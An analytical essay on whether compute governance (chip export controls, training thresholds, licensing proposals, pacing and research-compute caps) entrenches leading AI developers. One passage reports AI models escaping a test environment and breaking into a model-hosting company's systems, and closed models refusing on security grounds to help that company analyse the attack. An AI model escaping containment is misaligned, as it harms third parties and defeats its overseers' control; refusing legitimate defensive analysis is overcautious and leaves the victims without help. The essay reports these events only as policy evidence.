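# Whether compute governance entrenches incumbent AI developers

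## What compute governance is and what entrenchment would mean

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through compute, meaning the processing power used to train and run AI models and the chips and data centres that supply it. Governments do this when they restrict exports of AI chips, require companies to report very large training runs, or buy computing time for universities. Supporters favour this approach because chips and data centres are physical, which makes them easier to control than files and ideas. Critics argue that the rules will protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because large firms can handle paperwork, licences and delays more easily than small ones. This outcome is usually called entrenchment, and the dispute over it is partly about facts and partly about what the word means.

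### Why frontier AI needs so much compute

Developers train an AI model by running data through a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values, and correcting those values slightly after each pass. They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in AI laws, would take a single Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, about 1,600 years at top speed. A hundred thousand H100s would take six days at top speed, and longer in practice.

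Developers bear this expense because models improve predictably as more compute goes into training (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). At the leading companies whose spending can be broken down, chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of the total, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Serving finished models also takes compute. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half its 2025 compute to serve users and the rest for research and training.

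The case for regulating compute rather than data or algorithms rests on four properties that Sastry and colleagues identify. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and large amounts of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can withhold them, which is impossible with a published algorithm. Regulators can count chips and operations. Very few firms make the hardware. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Five of the paper's nineteen authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, an incumbent developer, though the paper treats concentration of power as a risk of the policy.

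### The tools, in force and proposed

Export controls are the most forceful tool in use. Since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. It tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold for the Chinese market. It partly loosened them later that year.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin, commonly including reporting. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above the 10^26 threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European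 Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier developers sets one at 10^26.

Public allocation means that a government funds or owns compute and gives it to researchers, start-ups or public bodies. The American National AI Research Resource, the British AI Research Resource and the European Union's EuroHPC programme all work this way.

Two other tools have mostly not been put into practice. The first would require cloud providers, which rent out compute, to verify their customers' identities and report large training runs by foreign customers. Researchers proposed these checks because a firm that export controls prevent from buying chips may still be able to rent them. The 2023 order called for the checks, but no general requirement appears to have taken effect. The second tool, a licence to train, would go further by requiring developers to get permission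 before using more than a set amount of compute. Export licences for chips already exist, but training licences remain a proposal in the United States and the European Union. Critics warn that they could create barriers to competition and lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms come to steer the regulator. An international registry of chips and physical limits on how many chips a user can link together are even further from adoption.

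### Entrenchment as a comparison

Entrenchment is a lasting rise in the leaders' advantage over rivals and entrants, compared with what would have happened without the rule. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest American hyperscalers, or very large cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), increased their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. In those two years the United States extended its export controls and the European Union began to apply its threshold. This does not show that the rules caused any of the increase, because the same companies were investing heavily in data centres for reasons of their own.

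It can also be a mistake to infer from a narrowing gap that a rule did not slow followers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower needed thirty months to match the leader before a rule and needs twenty-four months after it. If the gap would have narrowed to eighteen months without the rule, the rule has added six months to the time a follower needs to catch up. Whether that counts as entrenchment depends on whether the delay persists or was a one-time effect of developers hiring lawyers.

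Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so analysts have to estimate it from other industries, from firms just below a threshold, or from earlier trends. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides an example of such a trend. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year. Starting from 20%, it would reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. The calculation is deliberately naïve, and chip production may not keep up, but it assumes no regulation. Against that baseline, if the two companies' share doubled in the years after a new rule, that would not be evidence of entrenchment.

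### Three layers

Entrenchment can occur among chip suppliers, cloud companies, or AI developers, and a rule that strengthens the leaders in one layer may weaken those in another. For example, a government that provides public compute as credits for the big commercial clouds can start quickly and help small developers, but Sastry and colleagues point out that this can reinforce the power of the largest cloud providers. Export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy, which benefits their American rivals. They have also caused Nvidia to lose its lead in China, where Huawei became the main source of AI computing power during 2025, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

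Some firms operate at more than one of these layers. Google designs chips, rents out cloud capacity and builds leading models. Anthropic builds leading models on hardware that other firms own, and *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) observes that this makes it more vulnerable to their leverage. The market for models can therefore look open while the layers below it are closed. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues for studying the whole chain of dependencies for this reason, since several competing models may all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier.

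### How to measure it

Market share is the obvious measure of entrenchment, and it depends heavily on what one counts. OpenAI owns almost no AI chips but uses one of the largest shares in the world.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Corrigan gives the cloud shares of February 2024 as 31% for Amazon, 24% for Microsoft and 11% for Google, which together contribute 1,658. The remaining third of the market would add almost nothing if split among tiny firms and about 360 if split among firms close to Google's size, so the index was between about 1,660 and 2,020. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

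Squaring gives more weight to the largest firms. If five points moved from Google to Amazon, the top three would still hold 66% between them, but the sum of their squared shares would rise to 1,908. Similarly, the three held 67% in the second quarter of 2026, almost the same as two years before, even though Amazon had lost two points over the preceding year and Google had gained two (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*). The index, however, treats firms as independent even when one finances another, as Microsoft did when it agreed in 2023 to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits in OpenAI.

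The rate of entry, meaning the number of companies that join the leading group each year, comes closer to measuring what critics of compute governance fear. But companies reach the frontier of AI so rarely that one more or one fewer can change the rate substantially. Corrigan cares more about how easy it is to enter. In a contestable market, firms enter and leave without great difficulty, and the mere prospect of a newcomer keeps incumbents alert.

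A fourth measure is the time a follower needs to match the leader. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a short lag, but it covers only one field. The model came from Z.ai, a Chinese company, and China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A follower can therefore be only months behind on a test but far behind in revenue, and a rule might widen the revenue gap without changing the gap in ability.

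### The starting point in late 2026

According to the newest ownership estimates, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. (H100-equivalents measure AI chips by the number of H100s with the same rated performance.) Google held about 5 million, a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself. Meta held roughly a tenth. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate would raise the Chinese share to about 8%. Nvidia had designed the chips that provided over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

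Use looks different from ownership. Epoch AI estimates the compute available to the five best-supplied American developers in December 2025 as follows.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Where the compute comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
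| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, chiefly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

The intervals are wide enough that the order of the top two is uncertain. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute, and the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and other uses. All these quantities have grown since. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

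Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models now available to the public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch AI's general capabilities index in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Owning chips has not been enough to join this group. Microsoft and Amazon own enormous numbers of them, but their in-house laboratories appear to trail those of Google and Meta. Rivals also rent hardware to each other. In 2026, SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

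### What divides the parties

Training a leading model is a huge fixed cost, while running extra copies is comparatively cheap, so the industry tends towards few firms with or without regulation. Marty and Warin (2025) argue in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* that this barrier persists even after DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose low-cost model unsettled the market in January 2025, because clever design reduces the need for compute only marginally. Other economists think talent and efficiency can still help a newcomer overtake the incumbents. Regulation could do more to entrench incumbents if this second view is right, because a legal barrier may then stop newcomers who could otherwise get in, whereas it can do little harm to entrants already shut out by the cost of chips.

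Lawmakers can use a compute threshold to aim rules at the leading developers and exempt small firms, but only if somebody keeps raising it. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, so a training run at a fixed threshold costs a quarter as much after five years, and firms well behind the leaders begin to cross it. Training compute is also only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

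Having fewer developers may make oversight easier. Concentrated supply is one of the four properties that make compute governable, and an inspector can visit five companies more easily than five hundred. People who find this persuasive may accept some entrenchment in exchange for control. Others expect a few indispensable companies to end up steering their regulator, so they see entrenchment as a loss for both competition and oversight.

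## The case that compute governance protects the largest companies

Critics who fear entrenchment argue that large firms can absorb the cost of legal duties, that licensing gives someone the power to keep competitors out, and that the leading firms help to write the tests. They add that rules on releasing models fall hardest on developers who publish their weights, and that the resulting concentration is itself dangerous. Most of this argument dates from 2023, when the leading AI companies began calling for licensing.

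### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that a new agency should license the development of large-scale AI models, as Quartz reported. On 22 May he and two co-founders proposed an international version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). A body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. The body could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make the scheme workable. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would face no licences or audits.

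Three days later Microsoft, by then a major investor in OpenAI, called for a new American agency and a licence requirement for operating the most powerful AI tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023).

### The replies

The objection about cost came chiefly from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In 2023 comments to a US government agency, the institute cited the European Commission's own estimate of the AI Act's costs, $193,000 to $330,000 at the start and $71,400 a year afterwards. Thierer argued elsewhere that the regime Microsoft and OpenAI wanted would "absolutely decimate" small open-source developers, who had no way to comply with it (R Street Institute's *How Google and Microsoft's push for regulation could stifle competition*).

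Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, was more worried about the need for permission. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he pointed out that a newcomer would have to apply for a licence before building a model as good as the current best. An unelected board would have the final say over who may build the technology, and he thought it might become the most powerful group in the world. He also noted that many of the people who wrote the white paper arguing for such rules had ties to OpenAI and Google.

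Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, distinguished releasing a model (publishing its weights) from deploying it (offering it through a product or a paid interface). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deploy their best models and release few or none of them. A law on release therefore places no burden on them, and it may help them by burdening competitors.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described the harms they expected from concentration. If thousands of applications run on one model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same tool, one bad score can shut a person out of every job. A few providers would also influence what people may say to a chatbot and what opinions they hear from it. The firms that won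 a licensing regime could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Thierer went further, writing on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023) that authoritarian control over computation was the real existential risk and runaway AI a hypothetical one.

### How the predictions have fared

Training licences are still a proposal, so the central forecast that licensing would crush new entrants is untested, though several related claims have been tested in practice.

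Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the cost of reaching any given level of ability would keep falling, so licensing would delay the spread of that ability by a few years at most. They pointed to image recognition, where the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and to Falcon, a leading open model that they estimated cost under $1 million to train. The prediction has held up well. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese start-up working under American chip controls, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), this was sooner than many had expected. Some observers suspected Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of American ones, which the company denies. If they are right, followers can catch up at low cost only because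 a leader has already paid to develop a strong model.

Howard's estimate that "$100m or so" would buy a place among the AI-capable has held up less well. It was reasonable for the models of 2023, but Anthropic now spends more than that on computing and infrastructure every day. Although much of that money pays for serving customers rather than training models, it shows how much the cost of staying at the frontier has risen while the cost of any fixed ability has fallen.

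He also thought limits on compute would be impossible to enforce because volunteers could pool their gaming computers. The American developers with the most compute have had no need to try this. Chip controls are the closest test of whether such limits can be enforced. Smugglers have evaded them, but smuggled chips add only a few percentage points to China's small share of the world's AI compute. The controls therefore seem enforceable, though imperfectly.

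R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* records Thierer's doubt that China would follow American licensing rules. Chinese developers have since become the main source of strong open-weight models, and President Xi Jinping endorsed openness in AI in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. This complicates the critics' own case, because a licence that bound only American start-ups would still leave OpenAI and Anthropic facing Chinese competition, unless Washington also kept the Chinese models out.

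### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, revived the argument in October 2025 but directed it only at Anthropic. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*) and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the charge, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

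Sacks has repeated the accusation through 2026. In July he objected to treating Chinese open models as stolen goods, because American firms build on them. He cited the start-up Thinking Machines and the coding tool Cursor, which had both started from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 (ChinaTechNews.com 2026, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*). In September he suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for regulation, was "orchestrated" (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Some on the left share the worry. Noah favours regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (Noah 2026, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*).

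In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside audits of models above a compute threshold, with power to block or reverse a release, modeled on aircraft safety rules (Coin Insider). Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, replied in *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford the testing and that a ten-person start-up could not staff the paperwork. He compared the plan to letting the makers of branded drugs design the approval process for generic ones. Miller also listed chip export controls among the measures by which Amodei protects incumbents. That example weakens his case, because he says the controls drove China to build a fierce competitor to the American chip industry.

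In the summer of 2026, American officials twice improvised restrictions on leading developers' models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These cases show that a government with the power to hold back models will not necessarily use it to benefit incumbents, though two cases cannot show how a permanent body would treat a newcomer.

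### A regulator that the industry pays for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body, one resembling FINRA, the private, member-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal agency. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026) defines frontier models by benchmark scores rather than compute and exempts all others. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass before it could be sold in the United States.

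The critics' point about who writes the tests applies almost exactly here. Hassabis proposes that the body develop its first tests in consultation with the frontier laboratories and get most of its funding from industry. His safeguards include independent experts and open-source representatives on the board and, eventually, secret tests written without the laboratories. But the early tests would shape the later ones, and companies still working towards the frontier would not be consulted on them.

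FINRA's record gives some grounds for suspecting it of leniency. Kahn reports a former enforcement chief's view that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as restricted, it labelled none, while a consultancy counted at least 13 that qualified. Leniency does not keep firms out, but it can still favour large ones if only they can afford to treat fines as a running cost. Sacks accused one laboratory of capture, yet he thought the proposal had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation, although the laboratories would finance the regulator.

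### The open letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 prompted talk in Washington of banning Chinese models. On 24 July, four days after reports of a revived push for a ban, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) credits Nvidia with organising the letter, while *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

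The signatories argue that open weights create competition among developers and among chip, cloud and application companies, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a model after its release. They ask lawmakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to leave ordinary distillation alone, which stops short of rejecting compute governance. They also want more compute for start-ups and researchers, which a government could supply as public compute.

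By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026). The table draws on that list, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) and Lü's *25 Giants Raise the Open-Source Banner* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed 24 July | Sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model; plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years |
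| Microsoft | Signed 24 July | Rents out compute for any model; a large shareholder in OpenAI that wants other suppliers too |
| Meta | Signed 24 July | Free models undercut the subscriptions of closed rivals |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Signed 24 July | Invest in start-ups that cannot afford to train large models |
| Google, OpenAI | Signed 25–26 July | Sell mostly closed models; Google also rents out compute, and OpenAI is preparing a stock-market listing |
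| Amazon | Signed by 2 August | Rents out compute, including to Anthropic |
| CoreWeave, Nebius | Signed by 3 August | Neoclouds that rent chips to whoever needs them |
| SpaceX | Signed by 3 August | Develops its own models and rents data centres to Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Not on the list on 3 August | Sells only closed models; preparing a stock-market listing |

Anthropic's absence led to new accusations that it was using safety to defend its business. Amodei answered that he did not want a ban on open-weight models but wanted chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). Masnick replied that these measures would remove what makes open models good.

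A testing rule worded identically for open and closed models would still burden open models more. If testers find a fault after release, a closed developer can patch or withdraw the model but an open developer cannot, so a cautious regulator will demand more of open models before release. Amodei cites this difference as a reason for concern about open weights. The extra burden may therefore be justified and still entrench closed developers.

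That month, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Closed commercial models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open models instead. The break-in is an argument for controls on powerful models, but the refusal is an example of what Narayanan and Kapoor feared from dependence on a few providers.

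### Motive and effect

Sacks uses the word "strategy" to claim that Anthropic seeks rules in order to block its rivals. Miller at one point sets Amodei's motives aside and argues only that the rules would block rivals. The two claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder who sincerely fears AI persuades lawmakers to require a test that costs $20 million. That is a negligible expense for a company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing, but it is a tenth of all the money held by a challenger with $200 million. The test costs the same whatever the founder's motives, so the rule can entrench the leader even if nobody intended it to. A cynical firm can also lobby for a rule that fails to protect it, as Miller's account of the chip controls would imply.

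Commercial interest is also a weak guide to who is right, because everybody in the dispute has one. Chip sellers gain from more models, venture capitalists from more start-ups, and closed laboratories from fewer open rivals. Microsoft asked for licences in 2023 and helped lead the campaign against restrictions on open models in 2026. OpenAI's 2023 offer to exempt smaller projects is not clear evidence of its motive either, since firms far below the threshold were not the ones threatening it. Motive can help predict what a company will do later, such as whether it will oppose raising an outdated threshold. Deciding whether a rule entrenches incumbents requires evidence about costs, delays and entry.

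### The weakest link

On that evidence, compliance cost is the weakest part of the critics' case, at least for frontier developers. The top of the range that Thierer's institute quoted, $330,000 plus $71,400 for the first year, is about 0.4% of a $100 million training budget. That expense could bankrupt a ten-person company, but such a company isn't training a frontier model, and a compute threshold would exempt it. Testing a frontier model may cost far more than the Commission's figure, and delay may hurt a developer more than the expense. Even so, compliance costs would have to be large relative to the price of chips to stop a developer that can already afford the chips.

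Firms just above a threshold are the ones to watch, which is one reason the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has been contentious. The cost argument fails if compliance costs these firms only one or two percent of what they spend on training and does not delay their releases. The argument is stronger if developers start keeping their training runs just below the threshold, or if newcomers wait months for a test that the leading companies pass in weeks.

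Even if the critics are wrong about costs, their other arguments could still hold. A board can refuse a rich applicant as easily as a poor one, and a release rule can stop an open-weight developer that has plenty of money. The release rule threatens entrants most, because several challengers win users by publishing their weights. Evidence against this concern would be open-weight developers passing a compulsory test and publishing their models about as quickly as before.

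## The case that scale concentrates AI and rules can restrain the leaders

Defenders of compute governance share the critics' dislike of concentration but disagree about its cause. They argue that the cost of training and serving frontier models would leave a few companies in control even if no government acted, so regulation is not what prevents an open market. They add that rules applying only to frontier developers slow the leaders down and cost them money while followers catch up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made both arguments, and he has an obvious interest in them. Academic economists have also made the first.

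### Concentration without regulation

*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, starts from a 1986 paper by the economist David Teece on which firms profit from an innovation. Teece argued that this depends on appropriability, the degree to which inventors can control the knowledge they create, and on complementary assets, the equipment and skills a firm needs to use that knowledge. If ideas spread easily but only a few firms hold the assets, those firms take the market, regardless of who had the idea.

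Azoulay and his co-authors think generative AI is such a case. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep innovative rivals out for long. The scarce assets are the compute to train and serve models and large stocks of non-public training data. Early leaders then gain further assets, because users' activity improves their models and they build expertise in AI safety and governance. Newcomers end up building applications on models that a few companies control, as app developers do on smartphones. The economists also cite typesetting, aerospace, personal computers and disk drives, where a few firms often dominated even as costs fell and the technology spread.

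Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts the cost of a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars and counts five companies that have been able to spend that much, three of them without success. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a laboratory with less money can get more from its chips: improve algorithms and data faster than the rich laboratories, copy their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them.

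Amodei made this argument on X in August 2026, replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had accused Anthropic of wanting only itself and the government to decide who could use very powerful AI. Amodei wrote that AI "structurally" concentrates power, for reasons unrelated to regulation. He attributed this to the scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add compute. He thought open weights help somewhat but mostly shift power towards whoever has the most chips.

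This explains why the industry would be concentrated under any law, but a law could still concentrate it further. One item on the economists' list favours the critics, because if the leaders acquire expertise in safety and governance early, a rule that makes such expertise compulsory raises its value. Azoulay and colleagues wanted governments to divide up the scarce assets or force firms to share them, rather than rely on safety rules, and they expected strong political opposition. Failing that, they hoped a "rogue" technology giant would give models away to hurt its rivals. They had Meta in mind, but Nvidia now fits the description at least as well, because it gains whenever more people need chips.

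### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

If scale concentrates the industry anyway, a rule that slows only the largest firms should help everyone else. Amodei wrote in the August post that Anthropic tries to design its proposals this way. One of his examples was "pacing" that would slow the very best models but not developers who are catching up.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of ability appears in a given jurisdiction. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

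Amodei (2026) set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, and about the break-in at Hugging Face. He proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Frontier developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult and so need government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

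In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen this period substantially.

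Anthropic adopted a shorter wait on its own, as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributed the choice of 14 days, rather than 60 to 90, to commercial pressure. Neither version of the wait stops the company from selling the new model during that time.

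### What a 90-day wait does to a one-year lead

Suppose a leader finishes a model today and a follower will finish an equally good one in a year. They normally advance at the same speed, but the leader must now wait 90 days before using each new model in its research. If the leader could do nothing during the wait, its next model would come 90 days late while the follower's came on schedule. The gap would shrink from 365 days to 275, and to 5 days after four such waits.

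In practice the leader would keep working with its previous model and lose only the extra speed of the new one. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model, 90 days of work with the old model equal 90/*s* days with the new one, so the leader loses 90 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The table applies this formula to three illustrative cases.

| Speed of research with the new model, relative to the old | Days lost per 90-day wait | Gap after four 90-day waits | Days lost per 14-day wait | Gap after four 14-day waits |
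|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 15 | 305 days | 2 | 356 days |
| 2 times | 45 | 185 days | 7 | 337 days |
| No research possible with the old model | 90 | 5 days | 14 | 309 days |

The first row is probably closest for today's models. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, but that figure compares using AI with using none, whereas a wait removes only the newest model's advantage over the previous one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also argues that AI itself accounts for less than half of the speed-up, after allowing for the extra research compute that went with it. The loss from a wait will grow if each new model improves on the last by a wider margin.

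Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a fuller forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models the path to superhuman AI. The group estimated that a 60 to 90 day wait on every incremental improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks. Under the longer wait, a follower one year behind whose own progress continued unchanged would be about ten months behind at the first milestone and seven to eight and a half months behind at the second.

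A follower's progress might also slow when the leader's does, if the follower copies the leader's methods or trains on its outputs. Lifland and colleagues count this in favour of limiting the pace of American companies, since Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. It is a drawback for competition, however, because the followers that gain most from the leader's delay are those that make their own discoveries, which takes a lot of compute.

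The length of the wait also determines who has the better research tools. Under a 90-day wait, the leader works with models three months old, which are still far better than those of a follower a year behind. The follower has better tools only if the wait is longer than the leader's lead. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a wait of about nine months, which is longer than the six to seven months by which the best open-weight model trailed in cyber capabilities in October. If the rule exempted that model's developer, the developer could do research with better tools than the leader could lawfully use.

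### Capping research compute

A cap on research compute would restrain the leaders more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The company would then shift compute away from capabilities research, which includes experiments, training better models, and the internal AI work that supports both. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Most of the rest goes to safeguards and safety research. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a runaway phase of AI improving AI, by about a year.

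They also consider confining the scheme to frontier companies. A law could identify these by size, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends for frontier rules in general. Followers would gain much more from such a cap than from a short wait. If the leader could spend only 20% of its compute on capabilities research, a follower spending 66% could match it with about 30% as much total compute. By Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, SpaceXAI had about 36% as much compute as OpenAI. With the cap applied only to OpenAI, SpaceXAI would have had roughly 410,000 H100-equivalents for research against OpenAI's 350,000. A start-up with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute would still be far behind. And if the cap applied to both companies, OpenAI would keep its advantage of nearly three to one.

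The cap would help followers gain on the leader's models, but it would also make the leader a stronger competitor for customers. A leader that devotes 51% of its compute to customers instead of 19% can serve more than two and a half times as many requests, and it may lower its prices to fill that capacity.

Regulators could choose where a laboratory's extra safety compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can take this compute either from its customers or from its capabilities research. Taking it from research postpones new capabilities, while taking it from customers leaves their arrival dates unchanged. Gan's model has no rival laboratories, but extending it to competition suggests that taking compute from customers would reduce a leader's sales and preserve its technical lead, and taking it from research would do the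 reverse.

Leicht (2026) calls limits of this kind "fairly easy to game" in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not hold up under strong pressure to cheat, though they think more thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Leicht also notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving some of Meta's compute from research to serving users, and adds that a cynic might point out that Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. A cap would hurt a company with many users and a weaker laboratory least, so it would change the order of the leaders as well as slow them.

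### Where the brake stops helping followers

In August Amodei wrote that pacing would hurt the business of the frontier laboratories and help their challengers. In September he wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true because they concern different rivals. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all slow down equally, the gaps between them stay the same, and whoever leads when the agreement begins is likely to stay ahead. An exempt company further behind still gains on all three. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. They may share Amodei's fears, but a slowdown that preserves the ranking is also easier for a leader to accept.

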